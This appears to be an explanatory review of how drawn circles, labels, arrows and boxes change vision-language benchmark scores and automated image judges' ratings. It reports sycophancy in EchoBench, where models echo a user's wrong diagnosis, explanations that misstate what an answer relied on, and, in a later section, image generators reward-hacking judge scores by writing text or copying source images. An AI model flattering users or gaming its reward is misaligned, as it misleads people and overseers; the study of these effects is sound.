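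Tests with misleading text alone can't fill that gap. *Reasoning Dynamics and the Limits of Monitoring Modality Reliance in Vision-Language Models* (Sánchez Villegas, Lewis-Lim and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models with misleading hints in their prompts. Models trained to reason mentioned the hints more often, but their long explanations could still appear to rely on the image when the answer followed the text.

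In *EchoBench*, Yuan, Zhou and colleagues (2025) gave models medical images along with a user's wrong diagnosis. GPT-4.1's answer matched the wrong diagnosis in 59% of cases and Claude 3.7 Sonnet's in 46%, including errors the models might have made anyway. Models also agreed with the user more often on images with box-level annotations than on those with more precise outlines. All the misleading information was in the text, so this difference isn't evidence that boxes mislead models.

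## How much do benchmark scores depend on the markings used?

A marking can change a model's score even when it doesn't favour any answer. This matters most for visually prompted benchmarks, whose questions refer to points or boxes drawn on the image. Some questions are hard to ask without markings. For example, a model asked whether the wall beside the second window is closer than the floor below the lamp could fail by misunderstanding the description. With two labelled circles on the photograph, the question is just which point is closer.

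*BLINK* (Fu, Hu and colleagues, 2024) turned 14 classic computer-vision tasks into 3,807 multiple-choice questions, and several of the tasks use markings. In the relative-depth task, the model has to choose which of two marked points in a photograph, A or B, is closer to the camera. On the 124 test questions, people got 99.2% right and GPT-4V got 58.9%, where guessing would give 50%. A specialised depth model scored 97.6% on a separate set of questions from the same task, so the photographs contain enough information to answer.

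GPT-4V's low score on the depth task reflects difficulty finding the circles as well as any difficulty judging depth. Fu and colleagues examined 140 of its errors across all 14 tasks and found that GPT-4V gave the wrong location for a circle in 20% of them. This mistake was common in the depth task. A model that compares the wrong two points can give the wrong answer even if it judges depth well.

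The color and size of the circles also affected scores. On three tasks with 100 questions each, GPT-4V did better with red circles than with grey ones, and the best size depended on the task. Fu and colleagues chose a radius of 10 pixels for images 1,024 pixels high because it worked best on average. Chance can shift a score on 100 questions by up to 10 points, so it may have influenced the choice of size. Choosing the style that suits GPT-4V could also put other models at a disadvantage.

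### Sixteen ways to mark the same point

*Visually Prompted Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Fragile* (Feng, Lian et al., 2025) tested nine models on relative depth and semantic correspondence. In the semantic correspondence task, the model sees two images, such as photographs of two birds. One point is marked on the first bird and several on the second, and the model has to pick the point on the second bird that is on the same body part as the point on the first.

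The default style was a small red circle with its label above it. The researchers compared this with 16 alternatives, which varied the colour, shape or size of the marking, or the size, position or wording of its label. They also used two existing image collections to build a larger benchmark, VPBench, which has 35,088 annotated images, compared with 224 questions for the same two tasks in *BLINK*. The VPBench total is 16 times 2,193, so it probably includes each question once per style.

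None of these changes favours a particular answer, unlike the thicker box in Balasubramanian and colleagues' test. Accuracy still changed by as much as 21 percentage points, even though the photograph, the points and the question stayed the same.

The table shows some of the results for correspondence on VPBench. The last four columns give the change from the default style, in points.

| Model | Default accuracy | Blue circle | Larger circle | Smaller label | Label on the left |
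|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 65.0% | −2.1 | +0.1 | +1.9 | 0.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 63.8% | −4.0 | +1.4 | +0.6 | +0.8 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 57.9% | +0.1 | +0.2 | −17.1 | −6.0 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 54.8% | −0.1 | +1.0 | −6.0 | −2.3 |
| GPT-4.1 | 49.8% | −0.9 | −1.8 | −1.0 | −4.5 |
| GPT-4o | 46.4% | −2.1 | +0.3 | −2.6 | −5.9 |
| InternVL3-8B | 36.9% | −2.6 | +3.1 | −10.3 | −0.5 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 36.3% | −1.1 | −1.4 | −7.2 | −3.7 |
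| Gemma 3-4B | 30.7% | −1.5 | −0.2 | −1.2 | −3.1 |

In this task, changing the label affected accuracy more than changing the circle. A smaller label moved accuracy up or down by an average of 5.3 points, and a label on the left by 3.0. A blue circle moved it by 1.6 points and a larger circle by 1.1. In the depth task, the size of the marking and the placement of the label had the largest effects, while colour and shape usually mattered less.

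A likely reason is that the model has to answer with a letter. If it can't read a small label or tell which circle the label belongs to, it will get the question wrong even if it matched the two body parts correctly. The study didn't test this explanation. For colour, Feng and colleagues suggest that some models have learned to treat red circles specifically as a prompt, much as Shtedritski and colleagues concluded about CLIP.

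No marking style was best or worst for every model. The smaller label raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's score slightly but lowered Llama 4 Scout's by 17.1 points, moving Llama 4 Scout from third place to sixth. We therefore can't correct for a benchmark's marking style by adding a fixed number of points to every score.

The paper's summary goes further and claims that changing a marking from red to blue can completely change the rankings, but in the correspondence task this change only swapped seventh and eighth place. The two Gemini models took the top two places with every marking style, and Gemma 3-4B came last with all but one. Colour made more difference at the top of the rankings in the VPBench depth task, where Llama 4 Scout was ahead of Gemini 2.5 Flash with red circles but Flash came first with blue ones.

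These nine models are no longer the strongest, and the study can't show how sensitive their successors are to marking style. But markings still affected newer models, including Claude Opus 4.7, in Chen and colleagues' counting test.

### A leaderboard that moves

Feng and colleagues also showed how someone could make a model look better or worse by choosing which marking to use. Their example is InternVL3-8B, a small open model, on the depth task from *BLINK*.

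| Model | Default | Square instead of circle | Larger label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Scout | 89.4% (1st) | 90.6% (1st) | 85.9% (1st) |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 77.6% (tied 2nd) | 76.5% (5th) | 81.2% (2nd) |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 77.6% (tied 2nd) | 84.7% (2nd) | 76.5% (5th) |
| **InternVL3-8B** | **76.5% (tied 4th)** | **63.5% (8th)** | **77.6% (tied 3rd)** |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 76.5% (tied 4th) | 77.6% (tied 3rd) | 77.6% (tied 3rd) |
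| GPT-4.1 | 75.3% (6th) | 77.6% (tied 3rd) | 71.8% (7th) |
| GPT-4o | 71.8% (7th) | 75.3% (6th) | 72.9% (6th) |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 70.6% (8th) | 67.1% (7th) | 70.6% (8th) |
| Gemma 3-4B | 52.9% (9th) | 55.3% (9th) | 49.4% (9th) |

With the larger label, InternVL3-8B finished ahead of Gemini 2.5 Pro, a much larger model. (The paper's introduction credits this to the square, but its own table shows that the square lowered InternVL3-8B's rank.)

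The two changes in rank are very different in size. Every score in the table is a multiple of 1/85, so the test probably had 85 questions. If so, InternVL3-8B got 65 right with the default marking, 66 with the larger label and 54 with the square. It passed Gemini 2.5 Pro with the larger label because it gained one correct answer and Gemini lost one, which could easily be chance.

The loss of 11 correct answers with the square is harder to attribute to chance. If both versions used the same questions, chance would plausibly explain the loss only if about 30 or more of the 85 answers had switched between right and wrong. However, the researchers were looking for a striking case and describe choosing both the marking and the sample of questions to favour or harm a particular model. The example shows that someone could manipulate a leaderboard this way, but a typical change of marking style will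 have a smaller effect.

### Marker effects and small test sets

Even with the markings unchanged, a small benchmark gives unstable rankings. For a model with accuracy $p$ on $n$ randomly chosen questions, the margin of error is roughly

$$\pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

At 60% accuracy, the margin of error is 9.6 points for 100 questions and 3.0 points for 1,000. At 90% accuracy, it is 5.9 points for 100 questions, so scores are noisier on tests that models find hard.

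Feng and colleagues drew 1,000 random samples of 100 questions each from VPBench, all with the same markings, and the models' ranking changed considerably from sample to sample. Scores were steadier across samples from MME, a benchmark that relies more on general knowledge. The researchers attribute this to models' much higher accuracy on tests like MME.

To separate the effect of a marking from this noise, they compared each model's answers to the same questions with the default style and with each alternative. Every model had at least one style that made a statistically significant difference. One such result for a single model could easily be chance, because 16 independent tests at the usual 5% level would produce at least one false positive more than half the time. But chance would rarely produce one for all nine models, and a drop of 17 points on a set as large as VPBench is far too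 big to be noise, though many of the one-point and two-point differences could be.

Changing the markings usually affected depth scores less in VPBench than in *BLINK*, where individual models' scores shifted by up to about 15 points. VPBench's larger test set reduces the noise in measuring a marking's effect without changing the effect itself, so some of the apparent sensitivity on *BLINK* was probably noise, although the two benchmarks also use different photographs.

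Rankings on the *BLINK* depth task also changed when the researchers varied only the JPEG compression, at quality levels where people can barely see a difference, while rankings on MME hardly changed. So a change in rankings after the markings are changed doesn't by itself show that models respond to the markings' colour or shape. When a model is unsure, almost any small change to the pixels may change its answer.

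### Arrows that point at the answer

In *BLINK*, the markings are part of the question. Other benchmarks use images that someone had annotated for another purpose, and these markings can give away part of the answer. For example, a question might ask for the diagnosis in a teaching image that has an arrow pointing at a tumour. The test is meant to measure whether the model can interpret the scan, but with the arrow there, the model doesn't have to find the tumour itself.

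Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *MedQA-MM*, checked six collections of medical multiple-choice questions, 7,706 in all, for such shortcuts. Their screen found drawn markings or overlays on 4,970 of 13,940 images. Their list of possible shortcuts includes arrows that point at a lesion and circles or boxes around it. But an arrow isn't always a shortcut, since some questions ask what the arrow is pointing at.

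They narrowed the collection down and repaired a sample in four steps:

1. GPT-5.4-mini picked out 2,605 cases that might contain added markings.
2. GPT-5.4 removed those with only measurement marks, diagrams or similar features, which left 1,088.
3. Of these, 856 had a marking that directly located a finding relevant to the answer and that the question didn't need.
4. The researchers took 370 of the 856 and used an image-editing model to erase the markings. The software made several attempts at each image and pasted the result back only where the marking had been. A model then checked that the marking was gone and the medical content intact, and 200 cases passed.

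Medical experts reviewed 46 of the edited images and judged 45 of them valid, with a minor concern about the other one.

Sixteen model configurations then answered the 200 questions ten times with the original images and ten times with the repaired ones. Removing the markings lowered accuracy by 3.75 percentage points for Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, 3.55 for GPT-5.4-mini and 3.20 for the very small Qwen3.5-0.8B. GPT-5.4 and MedGemma-27B, a medical model from Google, each lost 0.05 points. The average loss across all 16 was a little more than one point, or about two questions in 200.

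This is a surprisingly small effect for markings chosen for pointing at the relevant finding. One reason may be that the models could often answer without the image. Across all six collections, 13 configurations of open models averaged 62.6% with the image, question and options, and 54.0% without the image. If seeing the whole image adds only about nine points, an arrow on it can't add much. An arrow also shows where the finding is but not what it is, so it helps little if the model doesn't recognise the disease or would have found the lesion anyway.

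A model's explanation can also mention an arrow that its answer doesn't depend on. GPT-5.4 judged from the models' explanations that the two MedGemma configurations used the markings in 41% of their answers, yet their average accuracy didn't fall without the markings. It judged that the Qwen3.5 models used the markings equally often, but their accuracy fell by 1.8 points on average without them.

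Wang and colleagues also calculated how often an answer that used the marking was right with it and wrong without it. The rate was 13.4% for Qwen3.5-35B-A3B and 1.7% for MedGemma-27B. These figures may overstate how much the models depend on markings, because answers vary from run to run and the calculation doesn't subtract cases where the model was wrong with the marking and right without it.

Words printed on an image can reveal more than an arrow can. The audit found 65 questions where visible text gave away the answer or strongly suggested it, but the researchers could safely edit only 15 of these images, and they didn't measure the effect on accuracy. In one case, the correct diagnosis was a twisted left fallopian tube, and a label on the image named that tube. The label didn't help the model they tested, which cited the labels for both the ovary and the tube and chose a diagnosis that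 involved both.

The audit also produced a new test, MedQA-MM, with 1,000 questions from three of the six collections. Models averaged 26.6% on it with the full input, far below the 62.6% on the original collections. The researchers also selected questions for difficulty and removed many that models could answer from the text, so the drop can't be attributed to the missing arrows. Without the image, models scored only 5.2%, well below the 20% or more expected from guessing. A score that low is possible only if the selection favoured questions that models tend to get wrong without the image.

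### What a score says about perception

A correct answer on the depth task requires several abilities. The model has to find both circles, read their labels, match each label to its circle and then judge which point is closer. Suppose (the numbers are invented) that a model judges depth correctly 90% of the time when it knows which circle is which, but it can match the labels to the circles in only 60% of the photographs and guesses in the rest. Its score is

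$$0.6 \times 0.9 + 0.4 \times 0.5 = 74\%$$

If larger labels let the model match the labels to their points in 90% of the photographs, its score rises to 86%, although it judges depth no better than before. A low score on a benchmark that uses marked images is therefore weak evidence of poor perception unless the evaluator also checks that the model can read the markings.

A high score is more informative. A model is unlikely to get 90% of 124 two-way questions right by guessing, and a written description of the images doesn't seem to be enough either. When Fu and colleagues gave a text-only GPT-4 detailed captions of the *BLINK* images, including where the circles were, it did no better than chance across the benchmark. So a model that scores 90% on the depth task can very probably judge depth between marked points, at least with that style of marking. But if another model scores 87%, the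 difference could come from the labels or the sample of questions.

For medical images, how well a benchmark score reflects real use depends on who will mark the images in practice. If a radiologist marks a region and asks the model what it shows, a test with arrows is reasonably realistic. If the model has to find the lesion itself, accuracy on images with arrows can overstate how well it will do, so evaluators need to test it on unmarked images.

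## Do drawn boxes raise the scores that automated judges give?

Most of the evidence on whether boxes raise judges' scores comes from one experiment by Hwang and colleagues, in which eight judges scored the same images with and without boxes. GPT-4o's scores rose sharply with boxes, but this was not typical of the eight.

### The FRAME benchmark

The experiment uses a benchmark called FRAME, which has 100 images in each of five domains: people, animals, illustrations, indoor scenes and outdoor scenes. Hwang and colleagues wanted images that matched their instructions to different degrees, so they made them in four steps:

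1. They picked random values for a few features, such as flamingos, three, a meadow, and drinking from a watering hole.
2. GPT-4o turned these values into an instruction for an image generator.
3. They changed some of the values, for example to four flamingos in a rainforest, and had OpenAI's image generator DALL-E 3 make the image from the changed instruction.
4. Human annotators compared the image with the original instruction and scored the match from 1 to 5.

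Changing more values was likely to make the match worse. The average human score is 2.57, and 321 of the 500 images fall in the lower half of the scale.

The judges were four OpenAI models (GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and the smaller "mini" version of each), three LLaVA models and Qwen2.5-VL-32B. Each judge received an instruction and an image and returned a score from 0.0 to 5.0. The researchers then altered the images in eight ways and had the judges score them again. Besides drawing boxes around important objects, they:

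- printed the whole instruction on the image
- printed one keyword from the instruction
- printed the words "Reference Image"
- changed the brightness
- changed the contrast and midtones (gamma correction)
- added a black border
- applied a beauty filter, for images of people only.

A co-author drew the boxes by hand with an online annotation tool. The paper doesn't explain how they chose the objects, or what they did when an image had too many objects or the wrong ones. The outdoor scenes have no boxes because their instructions describe landscapes and weather, not objects.

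### Which judges gave higher scores?

The table shows each judge's average score without boxes, then with them. The first five judges are from the paper's main results and the last three from its appendix.

| Judge | People | Animals | Illustrations | Indoor scenes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 1.65 → 1.90 (+14.9%) | 1.17 → 1.38 (+18.0%) | 1.62 → 1.60 (−1.5%) | 1.78 → 2.01 (+13.2%) |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 1.55 → 1.55 (−0.3%) | 1.02 → 1.09 (+6.6%) | 1.51 → 1.39 (−8.0%) | 1.38 → 1.38 (+0.4%) |
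| GPT-4o | 1.14 → 1.70 (+49.1%) | 0.67 → 1.19 (+77.9%) | 1.09 → 1.16 (+5.7%) | 1.14 → 2.05 (+80.2%) |
| Qwen2.5-VL-32B | 2.14 → 2.26 (+5.3%) | 2.12 → 1.97 (−6.9%) | 2.22 → 2.15 (−2.9%) | 2.95 → 2.92 (−0.7%) |
| LLaVA-1.5-13B | 0.67 → 0.71 (+6.8%) | 0.83 → 0.95 (+14.5%) | 1.21 → 1.15 (−5.8%) | 1.11 → 1.42 (+28.4%) |
| GPT-4o-mini | 2.32 → 3.07 (+32.2%) | 1.76 → 2.48 (+41.4%) | 1.98 → 2.00 (+0.8%) | 2.69 → 3.07 (+14.1%) |
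| LLaVA-NeXT-8B | 2.72 → 2.81 (+3.3%) | 2.81 → 2.97 (+5.7%) | 3.09 → 3.18 (+2.9%) | 3.19 → 3.35 (+5.0%) |
| LLaVA-OneVision-7B | 3.57 → 3.49 (−2.4%) | 3.17 → 3.00 (−5.2%) | 3.73 → 3.72 (−0.4%) | 4.51 → 4.33 (−4.1%) |

Drawn boxes raised scores in 13 of the 20 combinations of judge and domain in the main results, and in 21 of 32 across all eight judges. The paper's abstract describes the judges as "consistently inflating scores for manipulated images", which doesn't fit these results.

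Percentages exaggerate the effect of boxes on judges that give low scores without them. On images of people, boxes raised GPT-4o's score by 49% (0.56 points) and GPT-4o-mini's by 32% (0.75 points). GPT-4o-mini also gained more points on images of animals. Hwang and colleagues conclude that the larger GPT models are more sensitive to boxes than the mini versions, but for GPT-4o this holds only in percentages.

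Most of the overall rise comes from GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, whose scores went up by about half a point on average. The average rise for the other six judges together was only 0.04 points. GPT-4.1's scores rose moderately in three domains, but those of GPT-4.1-mini and Qwen2.5-VL-32B did not rise consistently. The paper gives no margins of error. With 100 images per domain, a one-point change on just three images can move an average by 0.03, so many of the small differences in the table could be noise.

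Boxes also had almost no effect on illustrations, where the average change across the eight judges was −0.01 points, compared with about +0.2 in each of the other three domains. Hwang and colleagues suggest that judges are most sensitive when a scene is complex and has many objects to recognise. That could explain the indoor results, but the illustrations also show up to five objects. Another possibility is that judges treat a box on a drawing as part of the drawing.

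### Boxes compared with text, brightness and borders

The next table gives the average change in points over the four domains that have boxes.

| Judge | Box | Instruction printed on image | Brightness | Black border |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | +0.52 | +0.23 | +0.03 | +0.04 |
| GPT-4o-mini | +0.47 | +0.26 | +0.02 | −0.03 |
| GPT-4.1 | +0.17 | +0.10 | +0.07 | +0.09 |
| LLaVA-NeXT-8B | +0.13 | +0.76 | +0.13 | +0.14 |
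| LLaVA-1.5-13B | +0.10 | +0.75 | +0.10 | +0.16 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | −0.01 | +0.08 | +0.08 | +0.14 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-32B | −0.03 | +0.20 | +0.08 | +0.06 |
| LLaVA-OneVision-7B | −0.11 | +0.88 | +0.19 | +0.02 |

Of these four changes, boxes had the largest effect on three of the OpenAI judges. The LLaVA models responded far more to the printed instruction, which was the only change that raised the average score for every judge in every domain, including outdoor scenes.

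The comparison is unfair to boxes because Hwang and colleagues tried only one set of boxes but several settings for most of the other changes, including 16 levels of brightness, five positions for text and seven border widths. For those changes, they reported the setting that raised the score most for each judge and domain. Choosing the best of many settings produces an apparent gain even when the change does nothing. If brightness had no real effect and each setting's average varied by chance with a standard deviation of 0.05 points, the best of 16 independent settings would show a gain of about 0.09 points.

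Picking the best of many settings may well have inflated the scores for the brightness change. The paper describes this change as making images brighter, but in 6 of the 40 combinations of judge and domain, the best setting made them slightly darker. The results for boxes don't have this selection problem, so a half-point rise from boxes is better evidence than an equal rise from a change with many settings.

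The paper also reports how often each judge gave altered images a higher average score, regardless of how much higher. GPT-4o-mini appears the most robust of the eight judges on this measure, with a higher score in 64.7% of cases. But it also had two of the three largest rises from boxes, on people and animals, which this measure doesn't show.

### Is a higher score always an error?

Drawn boxes can raise a judge's score by inflating it or by correcting a score that was too low. Suppose an image correctly shows three pianos, but the judge overlooks one and gives it a 2. If a box helps the judge find the third piano and it then gives the image a 4, the new score is more accurate. If the image has only two pianos and the boxes raise its score from 2 to 3, accuracy falls, but the average score rises just as it does in the first case.

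Judges could plausibly benefit from this kind of help. Kumar, Feng and Tang (2026) report in *MJ1* that judges struggle to base their decisions on what is in the image. When a judge had to write down its observations and check claims against them before scoring, its accuracy on comparisons of edited images rose by 3.8 points without any training. However, they didn't test drawn boxes.

One way to look for inflation is to compare the judges' scores with the human ones, but the scales differ. Humans scored from 1 to 5 and judges from 0 to 5, so the worst possible image gets 1 from a human and 0 from a judge. Stretching the human scores to the judges' scale gives

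$$h' = \frac{5}{4}(h - 1)$$

where $h$ is the original human score. An average of 2.66 for people, for example, becomes 2.08.

| Domain | Human average, converted | GPT-4o, clean | GPT-4o, boxes | GPT-4o-mini, clean | GPT-4o-mini, boxes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 2.08 | 1.14 | 1.70 | 2.32 | 3.07 |
| Animals | 1.90 | 0.67 | 1.19 | 1.76 | 2.48 |
| Illustrations | 1.70 | 1.09 | 1.16 | 1.98 | 2.00 |
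| Indoor scenes | 1.85 | 1.14 | 2.05 | 2.69 | 3.07 |

Without boxes, GPT-4o's scores are well below the human averages, even after the conversion. Adding boxes brings them closer to those averages in all four domains but moves GPT-4o-mini's scores further away in all four. By this comparison, boxes seem to make GPT-4o more accurate and GPT-4o-mini less accurate, although they changed both judges' scores in much the same way.

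The comparison is rough because the humans scored only how well the image matched the instruction, while the judges were also prompted to consider quality and coherence. GPT-4o could fairly give a low score to an ugly picture that matched the instruction. More importantly, a judge's average score can move closer to the human average because images that didn't deserve higher scores received them.

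A better test would check whether boxes raise scores more for images that humans rated highly than for images they rated poorly. FRAME has a human score for every image, so this test is possible, but the paper does not report how well the judges' scores correlate with the human scores, with or without boxes. Hwang and colleagues explain that they were studying robustness, not how good each judge is.

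The lower scores from LLaVA-OneVision-7B may be justified. The prompt describes the image as the output of an image generator, and nobody asked the generator for boxes, so a judge that takes them to be part of the output could reasonably treat them as a defect. Human annotators didn't score the boxed images in this experiment, which would have shown whether people also mark them down.

GPT-4o-mini's scores show the clearest sign of inflation, because they were already above the human averages in three domains for images without boxes, and boxes raised them further. We can't tell how much of GPT-4o's rise is inflation without the scores for individual images.

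### Comparing two images and combining changes

Automated judges often choose between two images instead of giving scores. To test whether altering an image affects these choices, Hwang and colleagues generated a second image for each FRAME instruction and asked GPT-4.1-mini which of the two was better. They showed each pair in both orders because judges can favour an image for its position. In the people, animal, indoor and outdoor domains, the original FRAME images won no more often than the new ones. Once altered, the FRAME images won more often in all four domains.

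This experiment didn't include boxes. According to a footnote, the alteration was whichever change had raised GPT-4.1-mini's score most in each domain, which was never boxes. According to the caption and appendix, it was the printed instruction.

Boxes are also missing from the reported results for combined changes. Hwang and colleagues tried pairs of changes on GPT-4.1-mini and reported the best pair for each domain. Four of the five pairs include the printed instruction. The pairs scored only 0.01 to 0.08 points higher than the best single change, a difference that could easily come from choosing the best of many pairs. The reported results therefore don't show whether boxes affect a choice between two images, or whether adding text to a boxed image raises its score further. GPT-4.1-mini would also be a poor judge for testing this, since it hardly responded to boxes under the ordinary scoring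 prompt, though it did respond when it had to reason first.

### Do newer judges respond the same way?

No published study seems to have repeated the FRAME box test on judges from 2026. The closest, *Do MLLM Judges Judge the Edit?* (Huang, Song and Chen, 2026), found the opposite effect.

The judges scored image edits, not images generated from scratch. Each judge received a source image, an instruction such as "remove the car", and the edited result. It gave separate ratings from 1 to 10 for how well the edit followed the instruction, the quality of the edit, and how well the edit preserved other details. Software drew a red box around the edited region. It located the region with a mask from the original dataset where one existed, and otherwise by comparing the images before and after the edit.

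The table shows how the box changed the average ratings across about 600 edits. GPT-4o used a scoring guide from VIEScore, an earlier evaluation method.

| Judge | Follows instruction | Editing quality | Preserves details | Sum of the three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | −0.39 | −0.95 | −0.86 | −2.20 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | −0.35 | −1.17 | −0.42 | −1.94 |
| Kimi K2.5 | −0.26 | −0.55 | −0.31 | −1.12 |
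| Qwen3.5-Plus | −0.34 | −0.64 | −0.36 | −1.34 |
| GPT-4o | +0.03 | −0.25 | −0.11 | −0.33 |

The box lowered the overall score from all five judges. It also lowered the overall score from a sixth judge, Qwen3-VL-32B, by 1.43 points. Every drop was statistically significant.

Huang and colleagues point out that the FRAME study never verified that its changes were harmless. In their own study, human annotators compared 30 boxed edits with the originals and found no case where the box had clearly changed how well the edit was carried out. But the annotators were told to ignore the look of the image, so this check doesn't rule out that a red line makes the image look worse or hides a detail. Scores fell most for editing quality, where a lower rating may be fair. The smaller drops in scores for following the instruction are harder to justify, because the annotators had checked almost exactly that.

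The boxes also made the judges agree less with people. Huang and colleagues measured agreement with rank correlation, which is 1 when a judge ranks edits in the same order as human annotators and 0 when the two rankings are unrelated. They tested five judges on two datasets, and the correlation fell in nine of the ten cases. The average fall was between 0.08 and 0.09, and the largest was 0.21, for GPT-4o on one of the datasets. Lowering every score by the same amount would not have changed the rankings. The lower correlation is evidence against the idea that boxes help judges see what matters, at least for edits, although the human scores were for images without boxes.

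GPT-4o appears in both studies, and its scores rose by half a point out of 5 in one and fell by a third of a point out of 30 in the other. Newer judges being better therefore can't be the only reason the scores moved in different directions. In the editing task, the judge can tell from the source image that the box was added, and one of its three ratings covers unwanted changes. The FRAME judges had no source image and gave a single score. The box also marked an edited region in one study and whole objects in the other. Testing the same judges on both tasks, with the same style of box, would help separate these explanations.

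The effect of a box may also depend on the starting score. GPT-4o gave the FRAME images about 1 out of 5 on average, so their scores had much more room to rise than to fall. For four of the five editing judges, boxes lowered scores more on the edits that humans had rated highest than on edits in general. One possible explanation is that boxes make judges less certain, which could raise low scores and lower high ones. But this can't explain every result, because GPT-4o-mini's average for indoor scenes started above the middle of the scale and still rose.

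Extra brightness, black borders and a keyword printed on the image also tended to raise scores in FRAME, but in the editing study each of them lowered the overall score for every judge. Printing the instruction as a caption raised the overall score for some judges and lowered it for others. The only change that raised all three ratings for all five main judges was a sentence in the prompt claiming that previous reviewers had rated the edit very highly.

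Huang and colleagues also measured noise, which the FRAME study did not. They had each judge rate the same 200 edits twice with identical inputs, and Gemini 3.5 Flash's two ratings of an edit differed by more than a point on average. As a placebo, they also re-saved images at slightly lower quality, with no visible difference. This didn't significantly raise or lower the judges' combined score, so the fall with boxes isn't just an effect of processing the image.

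The lower scores could affect how image editors rank. When the researchers drew boxes on only one editor's images, its rank among 17 editors moved by 0.7 to 2.6 places on average, depending on the judge. Under three of the five judges, boxes could change which editor came first. On a second dataset with eight editors, the marked editor's rank moved by less than one place and the top editor never changed.

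*MM-JudgeBias* (Lee, Park and Im, 2026), a broader test of newer judges, found that they still react to superficial changes, but it didn't include boxes. It had 26 judges score written answers to questions about images before and after words from the question were printed on the images. Stability was defined as 1 minus the change in score divided by the largest change possible. It was 0.933 for Gemini 3 Pro, 0.908 for GPT-5.1 and 0.767 for Qwen2.5-VL-7B. For an answer that first got 8 out of 10, a stability of 0.9 means a change of 0.7 points. The measure doesn't record the direction of the change, so it can't show whether the text inflated the scores. A June 2026 study examines how well multimodal judges withstand images altered to mislead them.

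### When a judge's score trains an image generator

An image generator trained on a judge's scores can learn to produce whatever raises them. In the clearest example, from *Training Diffusion Models with Reinforcement Learning* (2023), researchers trained a generator to draw a given number of animals, with a reward based on LLaVA's reading of the image. The generator learned to write something like the number instead of drawing the right number of animals. One picture had the words "sixx ttutttas" above eight turtles. Hwang and colleagues found a similar effect when they printed instructions on images, but here the generator added the text itself.

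*Post-Training Frontier Text-to-Image Models by Composing Preference and Rubric Rewards* (2026) reports that some reward models still encourage generators to add garbled text that nobody asked for. The researchers added a separate check for such text in each image.

Rewards can distort images in other ways too. *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning* (Hong, Kao and colleagues, 2026) trained the image generator Janus-Pro with several rewards, including one from a multimodal model that checks whether an image matches its prompt. The scores this model gave rose during training, while separate measures of image quality and human preference fell. The images often had duplicated limbs or merged objects.

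The reward model was poor at detecting such defects. It gave both images the same score in 149 of 202 pairs where only one image had a visible defect. Training on its scores still raised the generator's realism score on WISE, a separate benchmark, from 0.355 to 0.475. Adding a penalty for defects raised it further, to 0.560.

*Trust Your Critic* (2026) describes a similar problem with an image editor. The editor's reward had one part for staying consistent with the source image and another for carrying out the edit. The editor learned to return images that looked much like the source. These scored high on consistency, but the edits were often poor.

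No generator learned to draw boxes in any of these cases. This kind of training can only reinforce what a generator already produces at least occasionally, and stray lettering is probably much more common in generated images than rectangles around objects. A box also has to surround an object to look like a detection, which is harder to produce by accident than a few letters. Researchers could test the risk by taking a generator that sometimes draws boxes, training it on GPT-4o's scores, and counting how often boxes appear as training goes on.

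## Does asking the judge to reason make boxes count for more?

Boxes hardly changed GPT-4.1-mini's scores when it had to answer with a number alone. When Hwang and colleagues asked it to explain its reasoning before scoring, it scored boxed images slightly higher than clean ones. They suggest that the boxes guided its attention as it reasoned, but their evidence is a difference of 0.08 points in a single judge.

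### Three prompts for one judge

The experiment used the 400 FRAME images from the four domains that have boxes. It compared three prompts:

- The standard prompt told the judge to return only the number.
- The warning prompt also told it to disregard superficial changes that don't affect how well the image matches the instruction.
- The reasoning prompt told it to think step by step, explain its reasoning in detail and then give the score.

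With the standard prompt, boxes moved the average score from 1.36 to 1.35. With the warning, it went from 1.27 to 1.29, and with reasoning from 1.72 to 1.79. The change in the box effect between the standard and reasoning prompts is

$$(1.79 - 1.72) - (1.35 - 1.36) = 0.07 - (-0.01) = 0.08$$

The table gives the same calculation for all seven changes to the images. The first three columns show how many points each change added to the clean score. The last two show how much that effect grew or shrank when the judge had to reason, first in points and then using the percentages Hwang and colleagues report.

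| Change to the image | Standard | Warning | Reasoning | Difference (points) | Difference (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boxes | −0.01 | +0.02 | +0.07 | +0.08 | +5.1 |
| "Reference Image" printed | +0.03 | +0.03 | +0.07 | +0.04 | +1.4 |
| Instruction printed | +0.08 | +0.07 | +0.11 | +0.03 | +0.2 |
| Brightness | +0.08 | +0.08 | +0.10 | +0.02 | −0.2 |
| Keyword printed | +0.09 | +0.08 | +0.10 | +0.01 | −1.0 |
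| Contrast and midtones | +0.09 | +0.09 | +0.08 | −0.01 | −1.6 |
| Black border | +0.14 | +0.13 | +0.13 | −0.01 | −3.0 |

Reasoning strengthened the effect of boxes more than that of any other change, whether measured in percentages or points. For the other changes, reasoning weakened the effect of four of the six in percentages but only two in points, by 0.01 each, which is within rounding error.

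The point and percentage changes disagree because reasoning raised the clean score. Without reasoning, a black border added 0.14 points to a score of 1.36, or 10.4%. With reasoning, it added 0.13 points to a score of 1.72, or 7.4%. The border's effect therefore shrank by more than a quarter as a percentage but barely changed in points. Hwang and colleagues conclude that the warning and reasoning prompts partly reduce some of these biases, but there is little sign of a reduction when the effects are measured in points.

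The reasoning prompt raised the score for clean images by 0.36 points, far more than any change to the images did. The higher scores aren't necessarily inflated, because they are closer to the human average for these four domains, which is about 1.88 on the judges' scale. Even the boxed images stayed below that average. But the reasoning prompt also included "Score: 4.5" as a format example, while the standard prompt had no example. The high number may have pulled the scores up, so we can't attribute the whole rise to reasoning.

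### Is the difference more than chance?

Hwang and colleagues report no margin of error for these averages. A difference of 0.08 over 400 images equals a one-point shift on 32 of them, and a judge can give the same image different scores on different runs.

Every effect in a column is also measured against the same clean average. If GPT-4.1-mini scored the clean images 0.05 points too low when it reasoned, all seven effects in that column would be 0.05 points too high. Comparing boxes with the other changes avoids this problem. The other six effects grew by an average of about 0.01 points, so boxes gained about 0.07 points relative to them. None of the other six grew by more than 0.04 points, which is some evidence that the result for boxes isn't just noise.

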